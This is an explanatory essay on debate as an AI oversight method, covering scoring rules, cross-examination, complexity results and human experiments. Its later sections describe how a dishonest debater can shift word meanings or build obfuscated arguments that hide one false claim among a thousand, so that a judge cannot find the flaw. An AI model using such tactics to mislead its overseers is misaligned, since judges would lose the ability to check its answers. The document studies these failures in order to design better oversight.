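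The 2026 post proposes borrowing policy debate's ban on new arguments in the closing speeches. In a comment on the post, Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who works on AI debate, pointed to the 2020 payments as another option. If Bob ends with a false criticism, Alice can pay for one more round and answer it. This seems more robust than banning new arguments, because nobody has to decide whether an argument is new, but it requires a protocol that allows extra rounds.

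David Africa, another former debater, commented that human debate formats are more useful for learning how debate fails than for learning how to make it work. Human debaters learn to speak very fast or misuse buzzwords because judges reward these habits, and Africa has seen something similar in experiments with AI. Africa also warned that extra roles and rules could make a protocol harder to analyse.

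### Making exaggeration expensive

The honest answer to a question is often a probability. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

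Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring probabilities that gives the best average result to someone who reports what they really believe. One such rule gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome:

| | Chance | Honest debater's score | Dishonest debater's score | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
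| Claim is true | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| Claim is false | 2% | −3.9120 | −9.2103 | +5.2983 |

The honest debater loses by 0.0201 nats (the unit for scores based on natural logarithms) 98% of the time and wins by 5.2983 nats the other 2%. On average, the honest debater leads by about 0.086 nats per claim, or about 8.6 nats over 100 such claims.

The same holds for any other false probability. If the true probability is p and the dishonest debater says q, the honest debater's average lead is

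p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, called the KL distance, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so a debater who exaggerates or understates a probability loses points on average. This works only if debaters aim for the highest expected score, because a debater who aims only to win often will still exaggerate.

In a real debate, nobody may ever find out whether the claim was true, so the judge's opinion has to be used in place of the outcome. This weakens the guarantee considerably. If the honest debater says 99.99% and the dishonest debater says 96%, the logarithmic score favours the honest debater only when the judge is more than about 99.3% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano met this problem when they wrote out two honest arguments in detail. The largest disagreement about any single claim at the bottom of these arguments was roughly 100% against 96%.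 Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

Claims that depend on each other cause another problem. Suppose the dishonest debater says A and B are both true and together prove the honest answer wrong. The honest debater has good independent reasons for their answer, so they know that A and B can't both be true, but they don't know which one is false. If they give each claim a 50% chance, a judge who treats the claims as independent will conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true.

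Barnes and Christiano fixed this by having both debaters give the probability of each answer assuming that the earlier answers in the argument are correct. The honest debater now gives A a 50% chance of being true, and B a 0% chance if A is true. Multiplying these gives the correct 0% chance that both are true. The honest debater can state their beliefs accurately for any number of claims, however they are connected, because the probability that all of them are true is always the product of such conditional probabilities. They still have to convince the judge that B is false if A is true, and they may not be able to.

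### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misleading. Judges could then accept anything both debaters agreed on, and if they caught one debater lying, they could rule for the other. This is much easier than weighing two long arguments about an unfamiliar subject.

The assumption is false if both debaters lie, but Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't affect optimal play. Suppose that, with judges who follow the instruction, honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. The game is zero-sum and gives both debaters the same options, so at equilibrium each wins half the time. If one were lying, the other could switch to honesty and win more than half, so lying can't be part of an equilibrium, however the judge treats two liars.

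How the judge treats debates in which both sides lie may make a big difference to training, where both debaters start out far from optimal. Suppose an honest debater beats any liar 90% of the time, but a judge who catches both sides lying picks a winner at random. A debater who tells ten lies per debate wins half the time against a similar opponent, and still wins half the time if it cuts down to one lie. Its results improve only when it stops lying completely. Training usually works through small improvements, and Barnes and colleagues worried that this lack of a gradient towards honesty could make honest strategies hard to learn.

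A reader of their post suggested in a comment that the problem may be less serious. If a debate ends when one side exposes a lie, the debater who lies more will usually be caught first. If one debater tells ten lies and the other tells one, and each lie is equally likely to be exposed first, the more honest debater wins ten times out of eleven. This would reward gradual improvement, but it could also reward debaters for picking on trivial errors.

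Demski explored the problem by imagining a judge who can add only two numbers and has to settle the sum of a long list. One debater says the total is 91, because the first half of the list adds up to 50 and the second half to 41. The other says 92 and refuses to explain. Early in training, the judge has no reason to trust the figures for the two halves, so giving them doesn't help the first debater. If both debaters lie often, the judge may learn little about who is right even by catching one of them in a lie.

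Christiano answered that a debater who justifies their claims should beat one who neither justifies their own nor challenges the other's. Dishonest justifications might succeed at first, but opponents would learn to challenge them. He accepted that early in training, judges can't safely assume that unchallenged claims are defensible. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested starting training with human debates, so that the debaters wouldn't have to learn everything from wins and losses.

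*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Demski) proposed a way to do without the assumption. The judge assesses each reply on its merits, and a debater gains 1 point for refuting the opponent's last statement and loses 2 when the opponent refutes theirs. Debaters can also concede. Suppose a debater has just lost points for a lie and considers replying with another. The new lie gains 1 point, but the opponent will refute it unless the debate ends first. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, the lie earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points on average, so conceding is better. If a refuted debater lost only 1 point, the lie would earn +0.1 points on average and the debater would keep lying.

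This calculation assumes that the opponent can refute lies and that the judge doesn't fall for false refutations. If debaters can always find a convincing false refutation, their best strategy may be to concede early, whether or not they are right. The rewards are also no longer strictly opposed, which could discourage debaters from pointing out each other's mistakes. After discussing the proposal with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, Demski acknowledged that he hadn't given much of an argument for preferring this scoring.

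The training problem remained unsolved after these proposals. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, expects it to be solvable with enough people and computing power. The speaker adds, however, that how to choose between two wrong answers so that the model improves is "a little bit underexplored".

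## Cross-examination as an argument against shifting meanings

A debater who can no longer change the subject can still shift the meaning of their words. They use a phrase with two readings, one that makes a claim true and another that makes the claim support the conclusion. When the opponent attacks one part of the argument, the debater adopts whichever reading protects that part. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

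They ran into it in a debate about an iceberg that floats in a tub of water and has a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases and the water spills over. The argument depends on what "the iceberg" means:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would such an increase make the water spill over? |
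|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | No, because the extra ice under water only takes the place of the air |
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

Neither reading makes both steps true. But if the honest debater disputes the increase, the dishonest debater can say they meant the ice alone. If the honest debater accepts the increase and disputes the spill, the dishonest debater can go back to counting the air as part of the iceberg.

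The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues found that this worked only sometimes, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas. A debater had only 250 characters for a claim and its supporting argument. The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could also mean either the volume below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. Even "weight" was ambiguous, because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up very slightly.

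The judge can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters have so little space that they are ambiguous too. Asking what a phrase means solves the problem if the argument has only two readings. But an argument with ten ambiguous phrases, each with two readings, has 1,024 possible meanings, and the dishonest debater can tell from each question asked in the open debate where the next attack is likely to come.

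### Questioning a copy that can't see what comes next

Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination. Instead of making an argument, a debater may ask about something the opponent wrote earlier. The question goes to a copy of the opponent that was saved just after writing it and has not seen the later debate. The question and the answer may each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can put the same question to about ten separate copies and choose which answer to show the judge. None of this takes up the judge's time unless a debater quotes an answer.

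With a language model, the software can create such a copy by giving the model only the earlier part of the debate.

Suppose Alice is the dishonest debater in the iceberg example, and Bob asks a copy of her whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know whether Bob will attack the increase or the spill, so it can't choose its answer to protect the step he will attack. If it says "only the ice", Bob attacks the spill. If it says "the ice and the air", Bob attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If Alice later contradicts the copy, Bob quotes the copy's answer.

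Barnes and colleagues give a simpler example with prime numbers. Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but she counts 5 in both groups. Bob asks her to define "between" using inequality signs. If her definition includes 5, the groups overlap and she can't add their totals. If it excludes 5, the second group contains only 7.

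If Alice's copies answer consistently, her argument has a fixed meaning, and Bob can attack the step that is false under that meaning. If they answer inconsistently, Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

The first half of the dilemma works only if Bob can find the false step once the meaning is fixed and the judge can follow his attack. Cross-examination doesn't help with either.

The second half assumes that only dishonest debaters contradict themselves. Suppose an honest debater's copies misread a question 5% of the time. If an opponent asks ten copies, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and the rules let the opponent show the judge that answer and leave out the others. Showing the judge all ten answers would probably fix most of this problem. A reader of the post raised a related worry, that an honest debater might use the same symbol for different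 values at different points in a calculation, but thought that showing the context of each quotation would probably prevent confusion.

Alice can also try to avoid both halves of the dilemma by never saying anything definite. If asked whether a claim C is true, her copy might reply that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues answer that she then can't use C in her argument, because Bob can show the judge that she refused to endorse it. They hope that rephrasing the question a few times will either get an answer or show that she is being evasive.

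They call this reasoning "hand-wavy" and think that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule. This seems right. Some questions are badly framed, such as whether the King of France is bald, and an honest debater should say so. The judge then has to distinguish a fair refusal from an evasive one, and judges in the earlier debates were bad at this.

### When the judge can't read the whole state

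Barnes and colleagues also studied ambiguity in a formal setting, where they could prove results. In the 2018 proof, Alice writes down the exact state of a computer's memory at the midpoint of a computation, and Bob disputes one half of the computation. If the memory holds more than the judge could ever read, Alice can only describe the midpoint in vague terms.

Bob can cope with this in the first round because the start of the computation and the end that Alice claims are both fixed. If the claimed end is wrong, the correct midpoint differs in at least one bit from any midpoint that would lead to that end. Bob asks Alice for the value of such a bit and disputes the half of the computation that her answer makes false.

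By the next round, Alice has only described the states at either end of the disputed stretch, so both ends are vague as well as the middle. A huge number of exact midpoints fit some reading of the beginning, and a huge number fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. Bob can ask about individual bits, but if he asks about a thousand bits of a million-bit memory, 999,000 are still open. Alice can fill these in to suit whichever half he disputes.

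Cross-examination lets Bob treat Alice as if she had written out every state in full before the debate began. The argument runs as follows:

1. The software saves copies of Alice at the start of the debate. Bob can ask any copy for the value of a single bit at any step of the computation.
2. For each bit at each step, the copies give one answer more than half the time. (If they are split exactly evenly, Bob can expose the contradiction by asking a few of them.) Together, these most common answers form a complete history of the computation.
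3. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step in this history must be wrong, provided it starts and ends where she says it does. If it doesn't, Bob can show this by asking about one bit.
4. Bob knows where the wrong step is. Each time Alice splits the computation, he disputes the half that contains it, until only that step is left.
5. A single step involves only a few bits, so Alice can now state them all. If she gives the same values as in the history, the judge sees that the step is wrong.
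6. If she changes one of the values, Bob asks the saved copies about that bit and shows the judge an answer that contradicts her.

The last step is very reliable. Each copy gives the answer Bob needs with probability above one half, so the chance that ten copies all fail is below 1 in 1,024.

This method extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose witnesses may be exponentially long. For example, a short program can generate, piece by piece, a logical formula with 2^100 variables. Alice says that some choice of values makes every clause true. Nobody could write out all these values, but Bob can ask Alice's copies for the value of any variable.

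If Alice is wrong, every choice of values breaks at least one clause, including the choice that uses her copies' most common answers. Bob points to a clause that this choice breaks. If each clause has three variables, Alice has to give the judge only three values. Either these values break the clause, or at least one differs from her copies' most common answer. If Alice is right, her copies can all answer from the same solution, and Bob can't find a broken clause or a contradiction. When there are several solutions, the copies have to agree on one without communicating, for example by always using the first in numerical order.

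Ordinary debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because everything that affects the verdict is in the transcript. With cross-examination, the verdict can also depend on how Alice's copies would answer an enormous number of questions that nobody asks.

Complexity theorists had found a very similar result in the 1990s. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies debate games in which one or both players may forget earlier rounds. As Feigenbaum explains in the 1998 survey, if the player arguing for "yes" forgets and the other doesn't, these games can settle exactly the problems in NEXP. A forgetful player is in much the same position as a series of saved copies, because neither can adapt an answer to what came before, so each can stay consistent only by following a plan made in advance.

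Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *Debate is efficient with your time* uses "cross-examination" differently, to mean the rule about logic gates described earlier. That rule involves no copies and doesn't extend the range of problems that debate can settle.

### What Bob has to know

In the 2018 proof, Bob needs to know only the true computation, but here he also needs to know how Alice would answer, because the wrong step is in a history that exists only as the answers her copies would give. He can't find that step by questioning the copies, since the history is exponentially long.

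Barnes and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the two debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows everything the other knows. Bob can therefore predict what Alice's copies will say or, if their answers vary, how often they will give each one.

A reader objected that this doesn't follow. If two copies of a person race to solve different puzzles, each will concentrate on their own and won't know what the other has worked out. Debaters could likewise spend all their effort on their own side. The reply was that the debaters might share their internal computations as well as their weights, for example if one model had a separate output stage for each side. According to the reply, this was fairly uncertain, but less so than whether anything like debate would work at all.

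Sharing computations would make the assumption more plausible, but debate would then depend on building the models in a particular way. The justification wouldn't apply to two models from different companies. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on checking a single AI system, says it may be unrealistic to make even the weaker assumption that the two debaters have equal abilities and one of them is truthful.

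The result also concerns only optimal play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a July 2020 post that lists debate with cross-examination and other training methods, explains what such results mean. A method reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human can follow some strategy under which an optimal model gives the right answer. The human may not be able to verify the answer, and has to trust it because the model is optimal.

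In the comments, one reader argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so no real model will play these games optimally, and the results can't establish that real models are safe. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, and that they trust a learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it converges given unlimited data and computing power. The first reader's objection is a strong one for cross-examination, because an optimal Bob has to predict Alice's answers to exponentially many questions and find the one inconsistency among them.

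### How far the argument goes

Of the rules from 2019 and 2020, cross-examination has the best claim to exclude a whole class of strategies by its structure. To switch meanings successfully, Alice needs to know which part of her argument is under attack, and the saved copy doesn't have that information. This holds for every phrase and topic, however clever Alice is, so nobody has to list the ambiguous phrases or recognise the trick when it happens.

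The proof covers computations, where each question asks for one bit, so anyone can see whether two answers conflict. In English, a debater can answer "it depends", and two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning. There is no rigorous argument for extending the result from bits to English. Because the formal setting doesn't allow evasive answers, the proof is not evidence about the strategy that Barnes and colleagues worry about most.

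Even the formal part was hard for outsiders to assess at first. The proof was in a separate document, and one reader who struggled to follow it asked for the theorem to be stated in standard terms. The practical evidence was also thin, since Barnes and colleagues said only that the rule seemed promising in several examples.

Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, has no cross-examination. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem how to add it back without losing the protocol's advantages.

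### A game that may have no equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues suspected that the cross-examination game has no equilibrium. A debater wants to be unpredictable to the opponent but predictable to their own copies, which is hard when the opponent is also a copy.

They illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors for two teams of two. All four players are copies of one another, teammates have to make the same move or lose, and they can't coordinate in secret. If a team settles on rock, the other team can predict this and play paper, so the first team should switch to scissors, and so on forever. In the ordinary game, a player escapes this cycle by choosing at random, but here two teammates who each choose at random will make the same move only one time in three.

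Something similar could happen in a debate. If the error in Alice's hidden history is at step 500, Bob can learn to attack step 500. Alice then does better by moving the error to step 900, and Bob has to learn again. The proof gives Bob a winning reply to each of Alice's strategies, but it doesn't give him a single point of attack that beats them all. In this respect the guarantee is weaker than the 2018 one, where Bob could follow the same procedure whatever Alice did.

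Feigenbaum and colleagues' games avoid this problem because each player can choose a complete plan at random before play begins and follow it even after forgetting earlier rounds. In the team game, this would be like letting teammates flip a coin that the other team can't see. An equilibrium would then exist, with each team choosing the three moves equally often. But Barnes and colleagues' argument requires Bob to know Alice's history, and a secret plan would prevent that.

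They also worried that a dishonest debater could use the rule to delay or confuse the debate until it ended in a draw. They had no specific strategy in mind and proposed to look for one by testing. One obvious way to try this is to keep asking what words mean.

### Contradictions between separate debates

A saved copy has already seen the question under debate, so Alice can prepare a different story for each question. Irving and Evan's *learning the smooth prior* discusses an example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, meaning that producers respond strongly to changes in price, and raising the minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. A debater could say supply is elastic when defending stimulus in one debate, then say it is inelastic when defending a higher minimum wage in another. Within each debate, every copy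 would answer consistently.

Evan suggests extending the rule to the "zeroth debater", his term for the model before it has seen the current question. Bob could then show the judge that Alice would have said something incompatible in a debate about wages. This would force Alice to have one set of beliefs for all debates instead of a separate set for each, and would require little more than a blank copy of the model.

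The extension works only if the contradiction is small enough to show to a person. Irving describes a harder case, which he calls "lie via normalization". For example, suppose there are 100 rival explanations of some event, exactly one of which is right. Whenever Alice discusses one, she gives it a 5% chance. Her probabilities add up to 500%, but in a debate that covers only ten of them, the total is 50%, which looks fine.

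In this small example, Bob could quote 21 answers and show that they add up to more than 100%. Irving was thinking of networks of statements whose probabilities depend on one another, and which are far too large for any debate to cover. Rohin Shah thought ordinary debate might handle such cases by repeatedly splitting the collection of statements. Irving replied that he didn't know what these debates would look like or whether a person could judge them.

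### Substitutes for copies in human debates

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes.

The first is backtracking, which returns the debate to an earlier point if Bob questions Alice about something she wrote there and her answer isn't what he expected. Alice confirms her answer, and Bob can then choose his later moves again, knowing what she meant. Once a debate reaches the end without backtracking, each debater must have been able to predict all the answers that mattered to them. This has the same effect as if both had committed to their answers in advance.

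A debater who is losing could keep backtracking forever, so the method relies on debaters acting in good faith. Barnes and colleagues thought this was acceptable because they wanted to imitate a rule they already believed would work for machines. But debates with backtracking therefore can't show whether cross-examination works against someone who will do anything to win.

The second substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, he can issue a challenge:

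1. Alice's partner comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to the statement in question, and answers Bob's question.
2. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and sees both answers without knowing who wrote which.
3. If Bob's partner correctly identifies the answer from Alice's partner, Bob's team wins the debate.

If Alice hasn't changed her meaning, the two answers should be hard to tell apart. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tried this method and expected it to need some work.

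Readers soon noticed that Bob's partner can guess, and will be right half the time. A dishonest team with a 20% chance of convincing the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50% by issuing a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. If each team could make only one challenge and identical answers cancelled it, the challenge would also let Bob's partner read the whole debate, which might help the team coordinate later. One commenter called the guessing problem a fatal flaw and said a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

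The same commenter proposed using only yes-or-no questions, with Bob winning outright if Alice and her partner give different answers. This makes guessing useless and removes the need for Bob's partner. But Bob could ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree, such as a more sophisticated version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Alice and her partner could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. One suggestion was to reverse the question at random for one of them. According to another comment, Bob could word his questions so that "yes" helped his argument.

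Restricting the answers to "yes" and "no" also removes a judgement that Bob's partner was there partly to make, which is whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. If Alice says "dog" and her partner says "canine", a person can see that they agree. Another reader noticed that Alice's partner might be able to predict how she would change her meaning, and so give the same answer as her. This reader preferred to let Bob question Alice directly as soon as he suspected an ambiguity, even if he then had to abandon his line of attack and start another.

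## What human testers found: false arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

In August 2020, Barnes invited outsiders to play the dishonest debater. The OpenAI team predicted that the debater with the better answer should win, as long as they understood why it was good and had practised the honest strategy a little. Barnes wanted people who disagreed.

### How the tests worked

Most of the questions were harder ones from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. The rest were probability and statistics puzzles. The team had also tried reading-comprehension questions, in which the judge saw only quotations from a text, but preferred physics because it makes the judge deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed clearly what happens, but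 none of the debaters could explain why.

The tests needed people in four roles:

- OpenAI offered honest debaters $30 an hour and ideally wanted them to train for at least five hours a week over two months or more.
- Dishonest debaters had to be good at physics and very good at argument and deception. Barnes also wanted them to believe that some dishonest strategy should win.
- Judges were online workers, who had five minutes to judge the last round. They had to answer all five questions in a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but would still find the debate questions hard.
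- A "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as a judge, explained what the question meant without seeing the debate.

If the dishonest debaters kept losing, the team planned to recruit more of them or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 update describes the problems that came up and the rules that fixed most of them. It doesn't give the number of debates, the win rates or the judges' accuracy, so nobody outside the team can tell whether it reached its 2019 target of more than 90% correct verdicts. The update's main result is a dishonest strategy that the rules don't stop.

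Reaching 90% wouldn't have shown how debate would go with debaters more skilled than any human. Barnes told Filan that she didn't expect anyone to provide strong assurance about such debaters. She thought researchers might prove how a debate would go given assumed rates at which judges make mistakes and dishonest debaters find them. They would still have to assume that a person who sees the final exchange decides correctly. A dishonest win is more informative, because a stronger system could probably also find a winning trick that a human found.

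### An argument that neither side can check

The first clear case came up in late 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts out of two pipes. The dishonest side had a chain of claims based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which claim was false. The honest side had a simpler argument about perpetual motion, which a judge might have found more convincing. But then the judge would have been weighing two whole arguments about physics, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

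Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false. It has far too many steps to search, only a few of them are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can truthfully say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose Bob honestly says that it has smaller prime factors, and supports this with the test and a proof that the test always works. Alice says that it has none, because:

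1. it has no prime factor below some number X, and
2. it has no prime factor above X.

She chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true. Taken literally, this doesn't quite work, because one factor of RSA-2048 is below its square root and the other is above it. Bob can therefore always name a false claim, which is the second if X is below the square root and the first otherwise. But Alice can easily repair the argument by ruling out only the factors up to the square root, since any number that isn't prime must have a prime factor in that range. She can then split this smaller range at X.

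Now exactly one of her claims is false, and Bob doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, which would break RSA-2048. If he guesses each time, his chance of finding the factor is about 1 in 2^1000.

Bob can reply that one of Alice's claims must be wrong because his own proof is right. Alice can likewise reply that his proof must contain an error, although she can't find it.

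Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would win a real debate. Bob could explain that finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If Alice can't find a mistake in his proof, there probably isn't one, but his failure to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. They think other cases are harder to tell apart, and mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years.

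The example also depends on factoring being hard, and factoring records have recently been broken in quick succession. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, factored an 896-bit challenge number with the AI model Claude on 19 September, the second record in 16 days. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that RSA-2048 is still out of reach for ordinary computers. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys, but Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that 2048-bit keys remain secure.

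*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, still listed RSA-2048 as unfactored on 1 December. It estimates that the best published method would need about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record, or roughly a trillion years on a single graphics processor. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes speculation that an AI company has a better method, but nobody has published evidence of this. If debaters learned to factor such numbers, Alice would just need a different hard problem.

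### Hiding one false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also describe a method from formal logic for spreading a single error over as many claims as Alice likes. To defend a false claim F, she picks a proposition A that seems 50% likely to be true and makes two claims, "A" and "if A then F". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of her claims is therefore false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

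She then defends each of these claims in turn. To defend a claim G, she picks a new proposition B that seems 50% likely, and makes the two claims in this table:

| | "If B then G" | "If (if B then G) then G" |
|---|---|---|
| G is true | true | true |
| G is false, B is true | false | true |
| G is false, B is false | true | false |

The two claims together always imply G, so Bob can't attack the inference. If G is true, both claims are true. If G is false, exactly one is false, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether B is true.

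Each round doubles the number of Alice's claims but leaves only one false, so after ten rounds 1,023 of her 1,024 claims are true. Bob has about an even chance of picking the right half each round, so his chance of reaching the false claim is about 1 in 1,024. If the judge instead checks 100 claims at random, the chance of finding it is 1 − (1023/1024)^100, or about 9%. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims, and the judge's chance of finding the false one with 100 checks falls to about 0.01%.

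The recipe doesn't cover where Alice gets her propositions. If the judge could check a final claim only by working out whether each of the ten propositions behind it is true, Bob could work them out too and would know which half to dispute every time. Alice needs sub-claims that are easy to check once the debate reaches them, but whose truth nobody can determine earlier in the debate.

Counting problems can have this property. In the 2018 example about primes, Bob always knew which of Alice's two totals was wrong. Suppose instead that both debaters know the total for a very long range and can count exactly within any of 1,024 short blocks, but can only estimate the count for ranges of intermediate length. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. She splits it so that each half is about 4 too high compared with the estimates, each quarter is about 2 too high, and so on. If the estimates are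 good, only about eight of the 1,024 blocks end up with a wrong count. Bob has to guess at every split, and more than 99% of the time he ends at a block where Alice's figure is correct.

For ordinary arguments, Barnes and Christiano describe a looser method:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
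3. Make sure that it would really help your case if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same for these two claims, and keep going.

If Alice is lucky, she soon ends up defending something true. Otherwise she collects many substantial false claims that she is allowed to assume, which makes it easy to support a false conclusion.

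As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been using. They wrote out such arguments for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, they couldn't see which half contained the mistake, and they knew of no easier way to find it than going through every claim.

### Why the judge can't tell the two apart

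Suppose the judge checks a few steps of a long argument from Alice and finds them all correct. Alice says that the chance of an error anywhere is low enough to trust the conclusion, and Bob says that it isn't. The checks can't show whether Alice is honest or using an obfuscated argument, because every step is correct in an honest argument and nearly every step is correct in an obfuscated one.

Obfuscated arguments tend to be long, and a single error in any of many places can bring them down. Honest arguments for a layperson are often like this too, so the judge can't rely on these features to tell them apart. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two such honest arguments for comparison. One had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. The other had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached something the judge could decide. It also contained a claim on which the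 honest debater would probably have lost.

A dishonest debater's argument also differs from the debater's real reasons for a belief, but unfortunately an honest debater's often does too. A physicist may reach the answer by an intuitive shortcut, then have to build a much longer argument without it because the judge doesn't share the intuition.

Bob can still win if he convinces the judge that Alice could point to an error in his argument if there were one. This was how he could win in the RSA example. It doesn't work if the claim is false, if Bob doesn't know whether it is true, or if he knows it only from long experience that he can't pass on. Barnes gave Filan the example of an argument about mechanics that seems fishy to her because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and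 a judge is in this position most of the time.

### The assumption that fails

Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knew which half of Alice's argument contained the error. The rest of the proof still holds when her argument is obfuscated. The argument contains a false step, and the judge would rule against Alice if the debate reached it. But Bob can no longer lead the debate there, because he can't tell which half the error is in.

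The rules added in 2019 and 2020 don't help Bob. If a debater earns 100 points for winning and loses 2 for each choice of where the debate goes, Bob loses 20 points by following Alice's 1,024-claim argument to the end, and he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false claim. He therefore loses about 19.9 points on average by objecting, and does better to let the argument stand. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because Alice can fix the meaning of every claim in advance, and her copies can answer consistently without giving away the location of the error, which they don't know.

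Making both debaters copies of one model is no use here for the same reason.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, where a randomised judge checks a written argument without any opponent. If Bob can't steer the debate towards errors, the judge can rely on an argument only when checking it at random would expose a flaw. An argument short enough to check more or less completely meets this condition. A polynomial-time debater can write only a polynomially long argument, and a polynomial-time judge can read all of it.

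The other way is for the argument to be robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. If a false conclusion required errors in at least 5% of the steps, checking 100 steps at random would miss every error only 0.6% of the time.

This is a large step down from PSPACE, because somebody must now be able to work through nearly the whole argument. Debate can still help with arguments that are too long for an unaided person, but those arguments may have to be short compared with the computation used to train the model. Barnes and Christiano reached their conclusion because they couldn't see a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. They didn't prove that no protocol could do better.

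They thought the limit would matter in practice because an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out an argument whose every step a layperson could check. An expert's concepts make the reasoning short, but the expert may trust these concepts only because they have worked well before. To defend such a concept in a debate, a model could claim that the concept worked well on each half of its training data, and invite its opponent to dispute either half. But, as Barnes told Filan, neither debater is likely to remember the data well enough to know which half to dispute.

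Iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's related training method, has a similar weakness. In this method, a model learns to answer a question by splitting it into sub-questions and combining the answers. Barnes told a reader that an obfuscated argument there would be a split containing sub-questions the model can't answer. People can't always tell a bad split that leads to a wrong answer from a good one without going through the whole tree of questions. The problem therefore comes from trusting a large argument after checking only a small part of it, whether or not there is an opponent.

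### Two replies from readers

One reader suggested that Bob should start a debate about Alice's argument itself, and try to show that it is the kind of argument in which nobody could find a flaw. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that Bob's reasons might be hard to defend. He may be able to say only that he has solved a lot of physics problems and that this approach tends to get messy. Even if every other expert shares Bob's suspicion, it doesn't help him unless he can explain it to the judge.

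This reply probably works against crude cases like the RSA-2048 one, where the judge can understand why one search is harder than the other. How often it would work in other cases depends on how well experts can put their suspicions into words, which the team didn't measure.

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can understand. Bob could then quote any passage and demand the sentences that support it. Barnes said this works and is close to how she would expect to run debate in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write down, so it can only solve problems in MA. Barnes and Christiano added that with enough computing power to write everything out, designers could train a model to imitate a human checker and run it over both arguments, instead of holding a complicated debate.

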